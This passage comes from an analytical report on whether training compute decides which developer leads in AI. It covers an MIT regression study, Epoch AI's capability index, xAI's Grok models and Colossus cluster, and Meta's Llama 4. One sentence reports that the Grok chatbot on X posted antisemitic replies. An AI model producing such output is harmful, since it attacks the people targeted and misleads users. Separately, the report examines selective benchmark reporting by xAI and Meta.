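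The same comparison isn't yet possible for 2026. Only two models from that year, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, had both figures in the August table, and both models are Chinese.

### The study of 809 models

The MIT study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, covers models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, and corrects them for guessing. It then fits this equation:

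ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the corrected score as a fraction and C is training compute, which the researchers calculate as 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 0.85 for 70% and 2.2 for 90%. Log-odds are useful because a score can't go above 100%, so each further gain near the top takes more compute.

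The other terms separate three kinds of efficiency:

- The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The study divides its two and a half years into three periods.
- The developer effect measures how much better one developer's models are than those of small developers with the same compute, on average. The study estimates this for ten named companies.
- The model effect is whatever remains, such as an unusually good set of training data or a failed experiment.

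The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any of the effects by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

The effect for the last period is 0.692, which gives a factor of about 7.5. So a developer in late 2024 needed about 13% as much compute as one in early 2023 to reach the same score.

The researchers use a Shapley decomposition to measure how much each factor matters. It adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, differences between developers explain 14%, and shared progress explains about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. For the 122 models from the ten named developers, the share for compute rises to 45%, but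 36% remains unexplained.

The often-quoted figure of 80–90% comes from a different calculation, which covers only the best model in each period. According to the study, compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in its first period, and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the best in its last. Between the two, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The contributions were:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
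|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Difference between the individual models | −1.3 |

Extra compute would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. GPT-4.5's negative model effect means it did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models. Llama 2 70B did better for its compute than Meta's other models.

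The researchers conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. This doesn't mean that the company with the most compute will lead, because several companies may have enough.

### Efficiency of developers and of individual models

The study's largest developer effect, Nvidia's, is equivalent to 61 times the compute. Like Microsoft's, it is probably high partly because of small models that learned from larger ones. The five developers in this comparison are much closer together:

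| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13.4 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |

xAI and Meta differ by a factor of 2.8. The standard errors are so large that even this order is very uncertain, and the effects for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

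Still, a factor of two can decide which of two rivals is ahead. Suppose that Anthropic trains a model with 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and Meta trains one with 1.5 × 10^26, both in the study's last period and with average results for their developer. The constant β₀ is −21.10, so the predictions are:

- Anthropic: −21.10 + 0.789 × 26.00 + 0.692 + 0.740 = 0.85, or a score of 70.0%
- Meta: −21.10 + 0.789 × 26.18 + 0.692 + 0.535 = 0.78, or a score of 68.6%

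Meta would have 50% more compute and a slightly worse model. It would need about 1.8 times Anthropic's compute to draw level.

That example uses the coefficient for all 809 models, most of which are small. For the 61 largest models from the named developers, β is only 0.467, so extra compute has a smaller effect and differences in recipe matter more. On these estimates, Meta would need about 18 times Anthropic's compute to catch up. That figure is very rough, but it suggests that the coefficient for all models overstates what a leading developer gains from a larger run.

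Individual models differ more in efficiency than these developers do. With the average for each developer and period removed, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it would need 186 times as much. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 13.6 ECI points more than the original DeepSeek-V3 from a year earlier, with only 27% more training compute. If scores had risen with compute at the rate seen across the Llama 3.1 models, that gain would have taken nearly 30 times as much compute.

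### How reliable the study's compute figures are

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, progress at the top depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the models in the table above came out.

The study's 809 models provide far fewer than 809 independent comparisons of compute. Most come from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and many are adapted versions of the same base model. The study assigns each adapted version its base model's training data, and 770 of the leaderboard's entries share 211 base models.

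When the researchers excluded the 16 models with speculative compute figures from LifeArchitect.ai, compute was still the main source of improvement among the best models. But the best model in the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, and its compute figure in the study is also doubtful.

The study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token should count only the roughly 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. The study probably counted all 671 billion, since doing so gives almost exactly its figure. This may also be why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten named developers.

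Correcting the figure greatly weakens the check. From Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, the score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds, and the study attributes 1.5 of this to compute. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same β, compute accounts for about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the gain. (The study's breakdown also gives a total of 2.5, although the listed contributions add up to 1.2.) A full correction would also change β, because other models of this design have the same problem, so a quarter is only a rough estimate.

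The main result for GPT-4.5 is less sensitive to the compute estimate. Epoch AI's estimate is about a tenth of the study's, but with that estimate, compute still accounts for about 2.1 points of the 2.5-point increase.

The result also depends on the starting point. The study says the training compute of top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's figures, the factor is about 470. But Llama 2 70B wasn't the best model of its period. OpenAI's GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores nearly 13 points higher on ECI. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute grew by a factor of about 18.

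The 77% and 88% figures also depend on the choice of baseline, the amount of compute treated as zero. The study's coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-2. With a baseline that low, the calculation attributes nearly everything about a modern model to scale. With a baseline of 10^26 FLOP, closer to the compute used for GPT-4.5's rivals, compute's share falls from 88% to 55%, even with the study's high estimate for GPT-4.5.

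### Why compute matters less among close rivals

Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Age predicts height very well in a group of children and adults, but barely predicts it among adults aged 30 to 35. Likewise, training compute can have the same effect on every model and still be a poor guide to the ranking of a few models trained with similar amounts.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose that a model's score depends only on the logarithm of its effective compute, and that efficiency is unrelated to compute. The correlation between training compute and performance is then

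r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ compute and e is the standard deviation of log₁₀ efficiency. If efficiency follows a bell curve on this scale, the 41-fold gap between the study's 10th and 90th percentiles corresponds to an e of 0.63. The expected correlation then depends on how widely the models' compute varies:

| Compute at the 95th percentile relative to the 5th | Expected correlation |
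|---|---|
| 1,321 times, as in the study | 0.83 |
| 10 times | 0.43 |
| 3 times | 0.22 |

The effect of compute is the same in every row. These correlations leave out differences between developers, which would lower them further.

The same assumptions give the chance that the larger of two training runs produces the better model:

P = Φ( log₁₀(ratio of compute) / (e√2) )

| Ratio of compute | Chance that the larger run wins |
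|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

A developer with twice the compute of a rival releasing a model at the same time would have a moderate advantage, and one with a hundred times as much would almost certainly have the better model. Errors in the compute figures exaggerate the differences in efficiency between models, so the true advantage from more compute is probably somewhat larger.

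Range restriction doesn't explain the low correlation among the 14 models of 2025. Their compute varies by a factor of more than 200, so by the formula above the correlation should be about 0.8. The partial correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 is closer to 0.8, so release dates explain much of the shortfall, and reasoning may explain some of the rest. Range restriction matters more when comparing rivals at a single date, such as the five developers' best models in late 2025, if their training runs were of similar size.

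### Other estimates of compute and efficiency

Other studies also find that compute has a regular effect within a single family of models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the relationship was about the same. This supports the assumption that extra compute helps different developers to a similar degree, at least for Meta and Alibaba.

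*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used model families to estimate how fast efficiency improves. It measured k, the gain in capability per unit of log compute within a family that shares one recipe, and then how much capability rose each year beyond what the growth in compute would predict. With the first LLaMA family, k was 0.18 and the unexplained gain was 0.30 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.30/0.18), or about fivefold, per year, with a 95% interval of two to ten. The estimate is sensitive to k, because if compute helps less, better methods must have contributed more. The paper also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of compute, which may be wrong.

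These estimates vary widely. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews several and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, a developer that releases a model three months after a rival needs only about 56% as much compute to match it. This would help explain why release date predicts the 2025 scores so well. According to the post, capabilities had also recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data is a likely reason.

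Most of this work treats progress as shared by all developers, which is a problem when comparing them. The post's author acknowledges that one of their papers assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of that paper, argued that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than it estimated. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and by the post's figures, GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. If general progress over that month explained the whole gap, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. Nearly all of the gap must therefore have come from differences between the two developers or from errors in the estimates.

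A developer's efficiency may itself depend on how much compute it has for experiments, as Sutskever argued in 2017. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes a similar assumption but calls it contestable. If this assumption is right, the MIT study's developer and model effects include part of the benefit of having a large fleet of chips, because the study counts only the compute used in the final run. In that case, OpenAI may have been able to train GPT-5 with less compute than xAI used for Grok 4 partly because it had more compute for experiments.

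## xAI: Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the Colossus cluster

xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the most direct test of the claim that the largest training run produces the best model. When xAI released them, in February and July 2025, each had probably taken more compute to train than any model before it. Grok 3 was at or near the top of Arena for about five weeks, and Grok 4 came within a point of first place on ECI, but neither model ever led ECI.

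### Building Colossus

xAI trained both models on Colossus, a cluster it built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. According to Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage*, a page from an investment-research firm, xAI needed 122 days to build the first part, with 100,000 chips, and another 92 days to double it. The first part began running in September 2024. Dates for the second part differ. Epoch AI estimates that it was running by February 2025, while SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the number of chips passed 200,000 in May. xAI already mentioned a "200,000 GPU cluster" on February 19, in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), its launch announcement, which fits the earlier date better.

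The company later built a second site nearby. Epoch AI's estimates give this timeline:

| Date | Chips in operation |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 |
| February 2025 | About 200,000 H100s and similar chips at Colossus 1 |
| October 2025 | A further 110,000 GB200s at the new Colossus 2 |
| April 2026 | Another 110,000 chips of the same generation at Colossus 2 |
| Mid-2026 | About 1.4 million H100e at the two sites |

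Colossus was the largest known cluster of its time, but xAI had the least total compute of the five developers by median estimate. At the end of 2024, Colossus accounted for about 167,000 of xAI's 203,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI had nearly twice as much compute as xAI but used most of it for experiments and serving users. xAI could put about half of its chips into one training run.

### How much compute Grok 3 took

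Before the launch, Musk said that pretraining Grok 3 had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2 (Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). At the launch, xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the range for Grok 3 is 3.0 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 in its list of large models is 4.6 × 10^26, just above that range. Some outside estimates are closer to 3 × 10^26.

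A count of chip-hours also points to the lower figure. R&D World reported that Grok 3 took around 200 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is well known. If xAI used its chips as efficiently as Meta did, Grok 3 took

3.8 × 10^25 × (200 / 31) ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The figure could be higher if xAI did some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which can run up to twice as fast on these chips. Still, about 3 × 10^26 seems more likely than 4.6 × 10^26.

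In its announcement, xAI claimed that Grok 3 had "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". This claim is broader than Musk's, but roughly right for the models already available. Grok 3 took between 7 and 12 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which may have been just as large, came out ten days later.

At $2 each, 200 million chip-hours would cost $400 million, nearly as much as OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final training runs of all its released models.

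### Grok 3's results

Grok 3 entered Arena with a score of 1402. An early version that xAI had tested there under the name "chocolate" had already come first in every category. xAI also published benchmark scores for Grok 3 without reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Grok 3 scored 75.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the rivals xAI listed, scored 65.0%. The lead was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Grok 3 scored 79.9%, compared with 79.1% for Google's Gemini 2.0 and 75.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which took about a hundredth as much compute to train as Grok 3.

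The reasoning versions of Grok 3 caused an argument over how their scores were reported. xAI reported a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but used a method called cons@64, which counts the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. This can raise a score substantially. If a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts, its most common answer from 64 attempts will be right more than 90% of the time.

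xAI's chart showed the 64-answer scores for its own models but not for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected, because both of xAI's reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high when only the first answer counted. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Whoever was right about the etiquette, a score based on 64 answers is poor evidence for the value of a large training run, since it also reflects 64 times as much computing per question.

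Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out one week after Grok 3 and beat it on ECI. OpenAI's o1, available since December, was ahead of both. On Arena, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took a clear lead in late March.

However, Grok 3 improved on Grok 2 about as much as one would expect from the extra compute. It scored roughly eight ECI points higher with at least ten times the compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained about nine points per tenfold increase in compute. Grok 3 also benefited from six months of improvements in methods, so xAI may have gained slightly less from the extra compute than Meta did.

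### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning

xAI used the larger Colossus differently for its next model. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company described running reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on 200,000 chips. It had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A slide at the launch showed the same amount of pretraining for both models.

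These statements are enough for a rough breakdown. If P is the compute used to pretrain each model, and "pretraining scale" means an equal amount of reinforcement learning, then:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | P | 0.1P | 1.1P |
| Grok 4 | P | P | 2P |

About half of Grok 4's training compute would then have been reinforcement learning, an unusually large share at the time, and total training compute would have grown only 1.8-fold. If P was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little more than the 5.0 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's ECI table. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague".

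Musk gave a much higher figure, saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", as R&D World reported. That would be about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would have needed more than 14 months for that, but xAI released Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 3. Musk was probably multiplying the tenfold increase in pretraining from Grok 2 to Grok 3 by the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from Grok 3 to Grok 4, although the two increases apply to different parts of the training.

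Another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, credited Colossus with allowing ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival model used. Outsiders can't check this because xAI's rivals haven't published their figures. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI had not described Grok 4's training methods or data in any detail. xAI did say that better infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient, so by its own account the improvement didn't come only from more chips.

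xAI called Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world". It scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, nearly double the score of Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that considers several possible answers in parallel, got 50.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. xAI said it was the first model to reach 50%. The reception was mixed for other reasons, since the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network, X, had posted antisemitic replies shortly before the launch.

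On ECI, Grok 4 came second with 146.9 points, 0.6 behind OpenAI's o3-pro. The gap is well within the error bars, so xAI's claim to have the best model was plausible for about a month. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored about three points higher. By the end of the year Google and Anthropic had also passed Grok 4.

### Forecasts about Grok

Musk said at the February launch that Grok 3 was "in a league of its own", but this was true for no more than a week, if it was ever true. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, another DeepLearning.AI article, was more careful and took the model as a sign that more training compute "remains a viable path to building more capable AI". That judgement has held up well, but it concerns what one developer gains from scaling up and doesn't imply that xAI would lead.

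Shilov expected xAI to expand Colossus so it could pretrain the next Grok on an even larger system. xAI did expand it, but used the extra compute for reinforcement learning. Someone who forecast Grok 4's quality from the growth in pretraining compute alone would have expected hardly any improvement.

xAI's best ECI score didn't change from the end of July to the end of December 2025, although Sacra argued that owning Colossus would let the company "refresh models faster than labs still piecing together rented capacity". Over the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, improved their best scores by about 7.6 and 7.0 points.

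While xAI was building Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis wrote that the company was "positioned to leapfrog most rivals again on compute." SemiAnalysis was right that xAI would build quickly, and the two Colossus sites reached about one gigawatt by the end of March 2026. But OpenAI and probably Anthropic already had more than that three months earlier, when xAI's fleet was still the smallest of the five.

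### Two readings of the record

People who think training compute determines who has the best models can point to how quickly xAI caught up. Musk founded the company in 2023, and it released its first model that November. At the end of 2024 its best model ranked fourth of the five on ECI, and by July 2025 it was second, almost level with the leader. xAI had far less earlier research to build on than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so its unusually large training runs are an obvious explanation for its rise.

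The founders' experience may also help explain xAI's progress. Several had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and knew how to train large models. DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, had come close to the leading non-reasoning models by the end of 2024 with far less compute, so a large cluster was one way into the top group but not a requirement.

Sceptics can point out that xAI used several times as much compute as its rivals and got, at most, a brief lead. By the figures in Epoch AI's ECI table, Grok 3 took 10.6 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Grok 4 took 7.6 times as much as GPT-5. Given the MIT study's estimates of how much models vary in efficiency, Grok should have been the better model with a probability of about 88% in the first case and 84% in the second, but it scored lower in both. If the two results were independent, the chance of both would be only about 2%.

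That figure somewhat exaggerates the surprise. It comes from two comparisons that went badly for xAI and leaves out Claude Opus 4, which Grok 4 beat by about four points using perhaps three times the compute. GPT-5 also had a month more of general progress to draw on than Grok 4. Grok 3's ECI score is for the version without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason. Grok 3 mini, which could also reason, scored less than a point below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

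xAI's record is evidence against the claim that the largest training run produces the best model. Its compute probably helped it reach the top group, but rivals there were efficient enough to make up for a five- to tenfold gap in compute. If that efficiency came partly from experiments on larger fleets of chips, xAI's results are weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general than against the importance of the final run's size.

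### Grok inside SpaceX

xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the combined business in early 2026. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers. The first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor was Grok 4.5, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported in July.

Grok improved quickly that summer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), the new models compared with the older Grok 4.3 as follows:

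| Model | Release | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Before July 2026 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 61 |

Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's best models. It was less impressive on ECI, where xAI ranked fourth of the five developers a day after the release. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from compute, because Colossus 2 had grown a lot but Cursor had also brought experienced engineers and knowledge of how programmers use AI.

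Grok 4.7 followed in September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes its gains to a larger pretrained base model and a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks. In the company's own results, it scored 19.6% on legal work, against 6.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but only 38.0% on long tasks in a computer terminal, against 57.9% for Fable 5.1. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra beat it on chip design.

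When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October, each of the other four developers led at least one of the nine tests, but xAI led none. A larger test of xAI's approach, Grok 5, was still to come. SpaceX had told prospective shareholders in May 2026 that it was training the model at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

That same month, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, one of the rivals xAI had built the cluster to overtake. The rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

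Anthropic needed the chips because its models had become so popular that customers were running into usage limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for ten. Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference.

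The deal can't explain why Anthropic took the lead on ECI in June, because Claude Fable 5 came out about a month after the announcement, too soon for Colossus to have contributed much to its training. Anthropic already had very good models when it went looking for more compute. The rental may still help its later models, since Anthropic can do research on chips it no longer needs for serving users.

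SpaceX had good financial reasons to agree. If the payments covered only Colossus 1, with its roughly 280,000 H100e, the price would be

$1.25 billion / (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $6.10 per H100e-hour

That is about three times what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Google later agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which works out at $4.50 per H100-equivalent (H100e) per hour. At Google's price, Anthropic's payments would cover about 380,000 H100e, which would put about 100,000 of them at Colossus 2. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

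SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic's rent, at the full rate, would account for about half of that. Rental income on this scale was a strong reason for a company about to sell shares to the public to rent out chips, even if its own researchers had a use for them.

So the rental is weak evidence that xAI had given up on compute or found that large training runs don't work. It suggests that SpaceX expected to earn more from renting out its older chips than from using them for Grok, which had much less demand than Claude. In mid-2026 SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100e for its own models, more than five times xAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take Colossus 1 back if it needed the chips for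 Grok.

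## Meta: Llama 4 and the models that followed

xAI had the smallest fleet of the five developers and put about half of its chips into one training run. Meta did nearly the opposite. Of the five, only Google owned more AI chips, but the models that Meta released in April 2025 came from small training runs, and Meta ranked last on ECI for the rest of the year.

### Meta's chips and what they were for

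In March 2024, Meta announced that it aimed to own 350,000 H100s by December, as part of a fleet with computing power equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s (Meta, 2024). In October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, larger than any he had seen reported elsewhere (Meta, 2024, transcript). This was plausible, since xAI's Colossus then had about 100,000 chips. Meta later said that its cluster had 129,000 H100s and that it had emptied five working data centers to make room for them (Meta, 2025).

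Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s was about 15% of Meta's AI computing power at the end of 2024. Meta used much of the rest to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show users. According to Lockwood's public notes on AI infrastructure, Meta had disclosed by November 2024 that it used half of its GPU infrastructure for recommendation models. Industry commentators put the share at 50–60% in mid-2025, in a passing remark on a podcast.

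Meta had good commercial reasons for this. Advertising brought in $39.9 billion of Meta's $40.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2024, and Zuckerberg said better recommendations had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% that year.

How far Meta's models ranked below its compute therefore depends on which chips one counts. Meta ranked second of the five by chips owned. By Epoch AI's estimate of what Meta's AI laboratory used, it ranked third at the end of 2024 and fourth a year later. Its best model ranked fifth on both dates.

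### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta released two models on April 5, 2025, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. All three use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. In Maverick's expert layers, for example, every token goes to one shared block of parameters and to one of 128 others. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token should count only these active parameters:

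- Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Behemoth: 6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Behemoth's training run used about 23 times as much compute as Maverick's. Counting all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters would wrongly make the two runs look about equal.

The parameter counts come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The token counts for the released models come from Meta's model card, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Behemoth's token count is less certain because Meta said that its overall training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens, but didn't say how many of them it would use to train Behemoth, which was still in training at the time.

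| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 31 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 2.4 million | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
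| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 37 million (calculated) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Not released |

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta no credit for disclosing training compute, because the company published chip-hours instead of FLOP and left out its experiments. The chip-hours are still useful for checking Maverick's token count. Maverick's figures imply about 260 trillion operations per second per chip, or 26% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, which is slightly below the usual range for large runs but close enough to suggest that the count is right.

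Pretraining Scout and Maverick took 7.4 million H100-hours in total, which the 129,000-chip cluster could have supplied in less than two and a half days. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, at about 390 trillion operations per second each. At that speed, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 48 days. If Meta had used all 129,000 chips at the same speed per chip for 100 days, it could have trained a model with about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, within the range of estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI suspects that Meta never used the whole cluster for one full run.

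Maverick also benefited from Behemoth's compute. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's predictions, a method called distillation. Running Behemoth over 22 trillion tokens just to get those predictions would have taken nearly six times as much compute as Maverick's own training. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by training the two models together, so that Maverick could learn from predictions Behemoth was already making. But even Maverick's and Behemoth's combined compute is less than a fifth of what Grok 3 probably took.

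Meta's low rank counts against the claim that the developer with the largest fleet has the best model, but not against the claim that the largest training run produces the best model, because Meta didn't release a model from a very large run. Of the 14 models from 2025 compared earlier, Maverick had the least training compute and the third-lowest score, which roughly fits the second claim.

Scout is a small exception within the same release. It used nearly twice as much training compute as Maverick but scored 2.5 points lower. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters, which require more memory but little extra computation.

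### The Arena episode

Meta's announcement included an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that this score put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version that people could download was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

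Meta had partly disclosed the difference. It named the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta also described the version as optimised for conversation. Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models. However, nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the score didn't apply to the public model, and Meta used the score to advertise Maverick's performance for its price.

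Within days, Arena wrote that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the models' answers, promised to test the public version, and changed its rules. In the published answers, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted text, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

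Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions and that this one was tuned for chat. It told The Verge that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model, a response that heise online called somewhat evasive.

The public version did much worse. AI News reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. In early April, Arena's ranking had suggested that Meta had used its large computing fleet to build one of the world's two best models, but the corrected ranking did not support that. Both versions were Maverick, so the difference came from tuning rather than a larger pretraining run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documented 27 private tests that Meta ran before the release, which may have helped it find a version that voters liked.

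### How good the released models were

Maverick was a respectable model for its size. On ECI it beat Llama 3.1 405B by four points with a seventeenth of the training compute. Based on how the Llama 3.1 models' scores rose with compute, a Llama 3.1 model would have needed nearly 50 times Maverick's compute to match it. Meta made that efficiency gain in less than nine months, though some of it came from Behemoth. Maverick also scored the same as the original DeepSeek-V3, which used about 50% more compute.

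Post-training seems to have produced much of the improvement. In Meta's own MMLU-Pro tests, Maverick scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining (62.9% vs. 61.6%), but its lead grew after post-training (80.5% vs. 73.4%).

Some of Meta's comparisons with rivals held up less well. Meta said Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of benchmarks. In Epoch AI's August 2026 table, Maverick is ahead of GPT-4o but nearly three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash. Meta also called Maverick competitive with the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, but that model scored four points higher.

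The Decoder reported that in independent tests Llama 4 did fairly well on standard benchmarks but poorly on tasks with long documents, even though Meta had advertised Scout as able to handle 10 million tokens at once. Meta had trained Scout on passages of up to about 256,000 tokens and relied on it to generalise to longer ones.

In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison had Scout summarise a long online discussion. Its summary was 630 tokens long, compared with 5,584 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. He was unsure how much to blame the model, since it had been released only hours earlier and the companies hosting it might not have set it up properly. Meta was also still fixing bugs.

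### Why Llama 4 disappointed

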